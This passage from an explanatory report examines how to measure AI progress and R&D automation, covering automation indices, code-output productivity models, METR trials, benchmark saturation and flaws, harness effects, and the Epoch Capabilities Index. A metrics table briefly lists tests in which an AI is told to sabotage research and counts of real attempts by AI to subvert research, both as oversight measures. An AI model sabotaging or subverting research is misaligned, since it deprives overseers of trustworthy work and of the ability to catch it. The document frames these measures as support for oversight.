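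The 26% figure therefore means that for about a quarter of the work, a person could describe what they wanted and supervise while Claude did most of it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure is good evidence that the way people work has changed, but it doesn't measure speed. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks that people lead, and then gives agents 35 clean-up tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. If every task counts equally, AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but the original 100 get done no faster.

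The growth from under 1% to 26% is also difficult to interpret. The automation levels are an ordinal scale, and the index measures only the share of work that reaches AL4. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement in the models could have moved a large share of them up to it within a few months. Growth could then slow even if the models kept improving at the same rate, because the remaining tasks were further below AL4. Using Claude to rate Claude's work adds another uncertainty, since a new model might rate the same record differently from an old one. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of the records and having each new model re-rate the February records.

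### More code and the limit on speed

Code is easier to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been constant for four years before it rose, so the rise is unlikely to be the continuation of an old trend.

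Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain that month was somewhat smaller.

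Some of the extra code also does work that engineers would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work. Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to the job, so it didn't necessarily save four years of work.

Even if all the code were useful, research would speed up by less than coding does. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the limit. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

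1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast. Take a researcher who spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding and 20 hours choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the week's work takes 22 hours, so the researcher is 1.8 times as fast. If coding becomes free, the work still takes 20 hours, and the researcher is exactly twice as fast. No improvement in coding can take them past that limit unless the other 20 hours also shrink.

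New tasks can lower the limit. If the researcher has to spend five hours a week checking the AI's code, they become only 1.6 times as fast, even if writing the code takes them no time. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues found the same problem elsewhere in the company, where even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

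### From eight times the code to a faster researcher

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the eightfold rise in code implies that AI helped Anthropic's researchers as much as if they had all worked more than twice as fast at everything, though some of his colleagues disagree. His simplest model has the same form as Douglas and Verstyuk's, with code and other work in place of computing power and labour. In this model, if researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and now produce eight times as much code while doing the same amount of other work, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

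This exceeds Amdahl's limit because Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs the same amount of everything as before, while Kwa's model allows code to replace other work. For example, a researcher who can produce code quickly can test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which one to test. The data are also evidence against strictly fixed proportions. If every project still needed as much code and as much other work as before, researchers who went twice as fast would produce only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much, so either code has partly replaced other work or many of the new lines are worth less than the old ones.

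Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. A low elasticity means the two are needed together, like left and right shoes, and a high one means more of one can make up for less of the other. The table shows what his model implies if code output rises eightfold, coding originally took half of researchers' time, and they divide their time in the most productive way.

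| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup in coding itself | Share of time now spent coding | Speedup of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column barely changes, so we don't need to know the elasticity, which would be very hard to measure. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so it takes an enormous speedup in coding to explain the eightfold output, and that speedup frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their week coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough.

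However, the estimate is much more sensitive to how much a line of code accomplishes. Kwa's central guess is that AI-assisted code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the researcher's speedup to about 2.1. A reader of his draft suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that perhaps half of it had very little value, which would make the real increase about 2.7 times and the speedup 1.6. Researchers may also write more code because it has become fun, which would break the assumption that they divide their time in the most productive way. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, but a figure below 2 seems quite possible until someone measures the quality of the code.

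Faster researchers also don't make the whole laboratory equally fast, because they share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the overall pace rises roughly as the speed of labour to the power 0.55. Researchers who are 2.8 times as fast would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was well short of doubling its overall pace. With Douglas and Verstyuk's exponent for labour, 0.80, progress would be 2.3 times as fast. Whether the same count of code implies that Anthropic's pace has more than doubled therefore depends on an exponent that nobody has measured inside an AI company.

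### Testing the speedup directly

A randomised trial avoids most of these assumptions. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Because the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

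In this trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down by 19%. Beforehand, they had expected it to cut their completion times by 24%. Any figure based on asking staff how productive they feel could be wrong in the same way. A graph of code output would also have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown. Among the ten developers with usable data under both conditions, tasks with AI produced somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code as tasks without it.

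The developers used early-2025 tools on projects where they were already experts, so the slowdown is weak evidence about researchers at Anthropic in late 2026. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the original trial, and they took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both margins of error were wide and included no effect.

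METR warned in February 2026 that these estimates were probably too low because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Timing the work also became harder, because a developer can leave an agent running and work on something else.

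These problems will get worse as the tools improve, since the people who benefit most from them will be the least willing to give them up. A company could get around this by randomising something less drastic, such as which half of its teams get a new model two weeks early, and comparing how quickly the two groups finish projects they had already planned. This would measure the benefit of the new model over the previous one, which is smaller than the benefit of AI over no AI but more relevant to a graph of the current rate.

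Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but that software releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no corresponding increase, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). If coding were half the job, Kwa's simplest formula would turn 2.8 times the activity into 1.7 times the output. The formula would give the observed 1.3 times if coding were only about a quarter of the job. The smaller increase could equally mean that much of the additional code had little value, or that testing and product decisions were holding up releases. Developers also compete for the same users, so downloads could stay flat even if the software got better. AI research may work differently, since an experiment can be useful without being released. Still, the increase shrank from coding to releases to downloads, which is a good reason not to treat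 Anthropic's merged code as a measure of its progress.

### Fourteen measurements that companies could take

Better records inside AI companies could settle several of these questions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Some track the amount of automation, and others track its effects on progress and on people's ability to oversee the work.

| Metric | What it would reveal |
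|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | Whether models could do AI research, and whether they improve faster at safety research or at making models more capable |
| 2. Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything on the same tasks |
| 3. Tests with an AI told to sabotage research | How often the company's oversight would catch it |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight the models need |
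| 5. Computing power needed for a fixed score | How quickly methods are becoming more efficient |
| 6. Staff surveys | Where researchers think AI helps, and which teams gain most |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences matters such as which training runs go ahead |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Whether people are moving from doing research to directing and checking AI |
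| 9. Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Whether errors are getting past reviewers |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing people or widening the gaps between them |
| 12. How the company divides its computing power | Whether more of it goes to running AI workers |
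| 13. Computing power's share of research spending | Whether equipment is taking over from labour |
| 14. Actions that AI may take without approval | How much authority the company has given it |

Chan and colleagues argue that these metrics work best in combination. An increase in AI's role in high-stakes decisions, together with more defects in its work, is much more worrying than either change alone. Headcount is hard to interpret by itself. It could fall because money is short, and it could rise as automation advances, because people become more valuable while they are still needed for the parts that AI can't do.

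Several of the metrics would measure quantities that were assumed in the calculations above. Records of researchers' time would show which row of the table on code output is most accurate, since the three rows imply that researchers now spend 17%, 50% or 83% of their time coding. Data on defects would help show how much a line of AI-written code is worth. Computing power's share of spending would give a rough check on Douglas and Verstyuk's α of 0.20, which came from research organisations that spent most of their money on staff. If the right value for an AI company were 0.6, doubling its computing power would raise output by 52% instead of 15%, and faster researchers would matter correspondingly less.

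Companies may not want to publish all this. Chan and colleagues rate AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive because disclosing it would expose a company's strategy. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only industry totals. Anthropic has already published part of the list. Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. Within the R&D that AI itself was driving, the share was about 12%. One week is too short to reveal a trend, but monthly figures would show whether safety research was keeping its share as automation increased.

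Most of the 14 metrics describe how a company does research, and even perfect reporting of them would not show its rate of progress. Chan and colleagues describe the fifth, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score, as tracking AI progress directly. To calculate it, a company must first choose a test and decide which score counts as the same level of performance.

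## Do scores on single tests show the pace?

The simplest graph of AI progress plots the best score on one test over time. In 2017 two groups tried to make such graphs for the whole field, and one of them is still publishing.

### The first progress graphs

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, launched its AI Progress Measurement experiment to learn how much of the talk about AI was hype and which types of AI it needed to start engaging with on legal, political and safety questions. EFF said there was no good single place to find the best results on well-specified problems. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) collected scores from research papers, review articles and specialist websites, and graphed them separately for image recognition, chess, Atari games, speech recognition, translation and many other problems. The graphs used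 different units, so they couldn't show whether speech recognition was advancing faster than chess.

One of Eckersley and Nasser's graphs followed the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs. The organisers wrote new questions every year, so a higher score could mean a better program or easier questions. Eckersley and Nasser suggested also giving each year's questions to the most successful entrants from earlier years. This would also work for today's benchmarks if companies keep their old models available. The project stopped at the end of 2017, and EFF now keeps the page as an archive.

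The AI Index, from a team led by Stanford University, has lasted much longer. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017), it would measure technological progress as gross domestic product (GDP) tracks the American economy. GDP uses prices to add up things as different as cars and haircuts, but AI tests have no prices for converting a point in translation into a point in speech recognition. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) therefore kept its technical measures apart. Its "AI Vibrancy Index" combined trends across universities and industry, but it measured how lively the field was, not what its programs could do.

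Later editions showed tests saturating. AI Index (2021) reported that progress in language had begun to outpace the tests for it. Researchers had written SuperGLUE because programs had passed human level on its predecessor, GLUE, and programs soon reached human level on SuperGLUE too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that tests meant to stay difficult for years were saturating within months.

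### Floors, ceilings and the human baseline

Because tests saturate, a graph of a long trend has to combine several of them, usually by comparing scores on each test with human performance. The 2026 AI Index shows the best model's score as a percentage of the human score. *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), by Douwe Kiela and colleagues at the company Contextual AI, sets human performance at 0 and the best model in the paper that introduced the test at −1. Suppose that model scored 60, people score 90 and today's best model scores 75. Today's model would be at 83% of human performance on the AI Index scale and at −0.5 on Kiela's, halfway between the earlier model and human performance.

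Neither method makes a step on one test equal to a step on another. How long a test takes to saturate depends on how hard its designers made it as well as on how fast models improve, so an easy test can saturate sooner than a hard one even if models are improving more slowly. Kiela and colleagues found that recent benchmarks went from introduction to human level much faster than older ones, which may reflect faster progress, easier tests, or both.

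Models also improve in ways that a test score doesn't show. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18%. The first score is 2.4 times the second, but both are close to zero. A model could become much better at exploring a game and still score this low. ARC Prize learned more from going through 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning than from the scores.

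The opposite happens at the top of the scale. FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported 98% for the model of that name. Epoch AI normally scores models on the 41 Tier 4 problems it keeps private, so those percentages correspond to 36 and 40 problems. The difference of four problems can be described as a gain of ten points or as an 80% drop in failures. Only one problem remains, so the line will go flat even if mathematical ability rises faster than ever.

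### Sixty problems or one skill?

Between the floor and the ceiling, the shape of the curve depends on which problems the designers chose. In *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob gives the example of a version of FrontierMath with about 300 problems. If a new model scores 20 points more than the last, it has solved about 60 more problems. The same gain could mean that its developers found a training method that greatly improves mathematical ability, or that the model picked up one missing skill that 60 similar problems all required.

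Suppose another skill is just as hard to learn but appears in only three problems. Learning it adds one point, so the graph shows one advance as twenty times the size of the other. The designers didn't intend this weighting, but they could hardly have avoided it without knowing in advance which problems would become solvable at the same time.

Human judgements of difficulty don't solve this. Vaintrob notes that models don't progress steadily through FrontierMath's difficulty tiers. One model might solve 40% of Tiers 1–3 and 20% of Tier 4 while another solves 60% and 5%, so it's debatable which is better. She quotes Greg Burnham, who suspects that many of the problems need only a fairly direct use of advanced techniques. Such problems seem impossible to most people, who don't know the techniques, but may be routine for a model trained on the mathematical literature.

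Vaintrob calls a test of this kind a "grab-bag", meaning an assortment of tasks with a rule for adding up the results. She contrasts it with measures that have natural units, such as the length of task a model can complete, the time people save by using AI, or the profit an agent makes. She places measures whose units are specific to an activity, such as Elo ratings in chess, between the two. She is less concerned about unusually careful collections of tasks, such as GDPval, which aims for a representative sample of knowledge work.

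Elo ratings show what a defined unit can and can't do. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a match:

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

The Arena leaderboard applies a similar scale to votes by people who compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464. The 39-point difference means that voters would be expected to prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Stanford HAI describes the difference as a lead of 2.7%, but that percentage is meaningless because an Elo scale has no true zero. The scores measure voters' preferences, which may not track the abilities that matter for research or safety.

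"Twice as much" therefore has a meaning when a quantity has a natural unit, but the quantity may still be the wrong one to measure. A model that can take in twice as much text isn't twice as capable. The main argument of Vaintrob's essay applies Stevens's distinction between order and equal steps to the tests that AI companies quote most often. She says that the essay is rough and that she has no real background in benchmarking or statistics, but the argument doesn't depend on her authority.

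She accepts using grab-bag scores for rough rankings, for milestones, and to show how far one group of models trails another. She warns against extending the scores' trend lines into the future. When a score jumps, she recommends finding out which problems the model newly solved. To convey how much models have improved, she suggests showing their outputs side by side.

### How a scoring rule makes a jump

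Even a balanced set of problems can produce a misleading curve if the scoring is all-or-nothing. In 2022 several researchers reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in bigger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). When they counted only entirely correct answers, GPT-3's ability at arithmetic seemed to appear abruptly as the models grew, but it improved smoothly when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks just by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

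Simple probability explains the effect. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer. If the steps are independent, the model's chance of completing the task is p^10. The table shows two imaginary series of models, one in which p rises by ten percentage points a year and another in which the chance of a mistake on each step halves every year.

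| Year | Steady rise: success per step | Steady rise: test score | Halving mistakes: success per step | Halving mistakes: test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | 75% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% | 87.5% | 26.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% | 93.8% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% | 96.9% | 72.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 85.4% |

If reliability per step rises steadily, the models look useless for three years and then seem to take off. The score is p^10, which has a slope of 10p^9, so an extra percentage point of reliability per step adds 0.02 points to the score when p is 50% and 3.9 points when p is 90%. If mistakes halve each year instead, yearly gains in the score grow from about 5 points to 26 and then shrink to 13. An observer might report an acceleration followed by a slowdown, although the models cut their mistakes at the same rate throughout.

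Real steps aren't independent, and a model that corrects its mistakes will do better than p^10. But all-or-nothing scoring is common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, so a long solution with one slip near the end scores the same as a blank page.

The jump is sometimes real. For a company that wants to hand over a ten-step job without supervision, a model that completes it 90% of the time is far more useful than one that completes it 3% of the time. The whole-task score is the right measure for that company, and it did rise suddenly. Success on the individual steps, which did not jump, is the right measure of whether research sped up.

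### One model, two scores

A test score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model each problem, stores its notes and passes on its answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results, published on the same day in September 2026. In the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% and the run cost $26,000. In the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 99.9% and the run cost $19,000. The adapter keeps the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

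The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. With both enabled, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

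Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own coverage did so. But Astra's score came from the adapter, while Sol's came from the Standard harness. This mixed comparison shows a gain of 92 points, but the gain under the Standard harness was 55. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives them all the same conditions. The adapter may be closer to what a customer can get from Astra, and better ways of managing a model's memory are a real research result, but a graph shouldn't show them as an improvement in the model itself.

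Differences in testing can also make a company's claims hard to check. OpenAI said in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI tested the released model the following April and found a lower score. The test had meanwhile grown from 180 to 290 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, so the two scores may be based on different sets of problems.

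### When the test is wrong

Some of the problems have wrong answers or faulty wording. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected a grading fault in one Tier 4 problem and an error in the wording of another. GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved the first, and it solved the second once the wording was corrected. Each problem was worth about two points, so the model's score rose by about four points although the model hadn't changed.

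The test had many more faults than those two. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after human checks, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

Errors like these can create a false ceiling. Epoch AI corrected 12 of Tier 4's original 50 problems and removed seven, leaving 31 unchanged. If the right answer to every faulty problem had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old version. A graph of the old scores would have levelled off there, and people would probably have said AI was struggling with the hardest mathematics.

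Correcting the test can produce the opposite mistake. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31.3% on the old Tier 4 by the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the new one in June. Under the same pessimistic assumption about the faulty problems, GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved about half of the sound ones, so a line from 31% to 88% could overstate the half-year's gain by about 19 points. A graph should use only scores from the corrected version, which means testing the older models on it too.

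SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, has flaws that can lower or raise scores. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved only the others would score about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores without any gain in skill. A score above 84% might therefore reflect memory as much as ability.

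Stanford HAI says that a review of nine benchmarks found that between 2% and 42% of questions were invalid, with the highest rate in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be invalid. If so, the 42% represents 21 of those 50 questions, and the error rate for GSM8K as a whole could be far lower.

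### Rankings, milestones and lags

Rankings are more reliable than scores. Epoch AI found that models ranked in a similar order on the corrected FrontierMath, although all their scores rose. This makes sense because every model usually loses the same point on a faulty problem. The order is less reliable when two models are only a problem or two apart, or when a company has trained its model on the test's questions.

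Milestones are also useful if they name the test, the conditions and the date. OpenAI's o3, announced in late 2024, scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and was the first model to beat the human experts' score of 81.2%. That claim doesn't depend on equal differences in score representing equal gains in ability. It also doesn't show that o3 could do a scientist's job, which rarely involves answering multiple-choice questions.

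Time lags between models with similar scores come closest to measuring speed. In February 2025, the 17 December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 had an Arena rating of 1,405. DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek on 20 January 2025, had 1,400, so DeepSeek had nearly matched o1 within about five weeks. Stretching or squeezing the rating scale wouldn't change that lag, because it is the time between two models at about the same level. Both models must take the same version of the test under the same conditions, and the comparison fails at the test's maximum score, which all models eventually reach.

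But a lag doesn't show how fast the leader is moving. If one company copied each of another's advances five weeks later, the lag would stay at five weeks whether the leader was speeding up or slowing down. To measure the leader's speed, researchers have to compare this year's gains with last year's, and a single test rarely separates the best models for long enough to do that. Several groups have therefore tried to combine many tests into one scale.

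## Does combining many tests into one index give a sound scale?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from up to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers co-wrote.

### Joining the tests together

Overlapping results let us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model P scores 50% on an easy test, model Q scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on a hard one, and model R scores 50% on the hard one. P and R share no test, but Q is well ahead of P and well behind R, so we can rank R above P. To measure the gap between them, we need a rule for converting scores into distances.

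Ho and colleagues use this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy problems with very hard ones. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

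A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that level scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%. If the slope is 3, a model one unit above scores 95%. In the example, suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. P is then at 0 and Q is at 2. Q scores 12% on the hard test, so that test is two units above Q, at 4. R is also at 4, which puts it four units ahead of P.

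Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the models' capabilities, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The scores cover only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

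The scores can't determine a zero or a unit for the scale. If we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predicted scores. The predicted scores also stay the same if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the choice of scale doesn't affect a slope ratio.

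An ECI value means little by itself, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that the index has no human baseline and no value that corresponds to AGI. But readers can relate a value to scores on particular tests. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ECI of 130, scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 1% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, scored 87% and 25% on the same tests.

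A single number also leaves out real differences between models. The formula predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models do better than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found a second dimension alongside general capability. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Adding coding tests to the index would therefore tend to raise Anthropic's models relative to their rivals.

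The result also depends on how designers group problems into benchmarks. The fit uses each benchmark's overall score rather than the answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

### A straight line or a bent one

Ho and colleagues put no dates into the fit, so the method doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time. They found that record-setting models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's improvement is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 ECI points. They repeated the fit 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64, so the overall trend doesn't depend on one or two tests.

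They also let the trend line bend once, wherever it fitted best. The bend came in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The slope ratio was 1.95, just short of the 2 that Ho and colleagues required to count an acceleration as detected. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

Epoch AI reports that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. The table shows some of the record-setting models and their values as of early September 2026.

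| Model | Release | ECI | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

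Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, much less than either model's margin of error. The 36-point rise since GPT-4 is far more certain.

The bend comes five months before the first reasoning models, which may be because the fitted line can bend but cannot jump. Epoch AI found that these models brought both a one-off jump and a faster trend. Suppose the record rises by 6 points a year, jumps by 4 points in September 2024, and then rises by 14 points a year. If we extend the later line backwards, it meets the earlier one in March 2024. Fitting a single bend would probably place it near there, although nothing happened in March. Forecasters need to know how much of the gain was a one-off jump, because it would not continue as a steeper trend might.

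The distances between older models also change when Epoch AI refits the index to new data. OpenAI's o1 scored 140.8 in an earlier edition with 39 benchmarks and 142.7 in the September 2026 edition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, because those two values define the scale. The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 was 1.2 times the gain from o1 to GPT-5 in the earlier edition and 1.7 times in the later one, although none of the three models had changed. For this reason, a slope calculated from three or four models is unreliable, and a graph shouldn't mix values from different editions.

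### How often the method raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues used simulated data, where they knew the right answer, to test how soon their method would detect a future acceleration. The simulated models improved at a steady rate until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and then two, four or eight times as fast. Each model took a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks, and its scores included random noise. Ho and colleagues built the index from these scores, fitted a trend line that could bend once, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

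With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, provided that all the models had sped up. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, but raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also found accelerations in an average of 38% of simulations that had none (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period covered). Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method always catches a real doubling. In 100 such cases, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further and combining it with other evidence.

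The bend in 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95, is some evidence of an acceleration, but it can't establish one alone because the method so often finds accelerations in steady data. The simulations also made the method's task easier than it is with real data, because the simulated benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. They therefore can't show what happens if designers switch to a different kind of test just as the models change.

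### The curve sets the distances

More data would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't make the intervals equal. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the ECI's intervals come from its modelling assumptions, as IQ's do. The ECI uses a logistic curve to convert scores into distances, and a different curve would give different distances for the same scores.

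To get from a score s back to a distance, we turn the formula around:

C_m − D_b = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ α_b

With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% is worth 0.99 units of capability and a rise from 95% to 99% is worth 1.65, or 1.66 times as much. We could instead use the cumulative normal curve, which comes from the bell curve and has a very similar S shape, or a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%.

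| Curve | Rise from 50% to 73% | Rise from 95% to 99% | Second rise ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Each row has its own arbitrary unit, so only the last column can be compared across rows. The four-point improvement counts as a much larger gain than the 23-point one under the logistic curve, a slightly larger one under the normal curve, and a much smaller one under the straight line. We can't determine from the scores which curve is right. Ho and colleagues found that the straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

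Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the index as a whole, because a model near the top of one benchmark usually scores in the middle of a harder one, where the curves nearly agree. He also found that replacing every ECI value with the model's rank barely changes the overall picture, since the ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with the original values.

However, two scales can be highly correlated and still give different slope ratios. Suppose models are spread evenly along one scale, and a second scale counts each point in the upper half for half as much. The two scales have a correlation of 0.99. But if progress on the first scale doubles in speed at the halfway point, progress on the second doesn't speed up. Epoch AI's code is public and a fit takes only seconds, so anyone could test how much this matters for the 2024 bend by recalculating the slope ratio with each curve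 and seeing whether it stays near 1.95. The same check would be useful for Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI.

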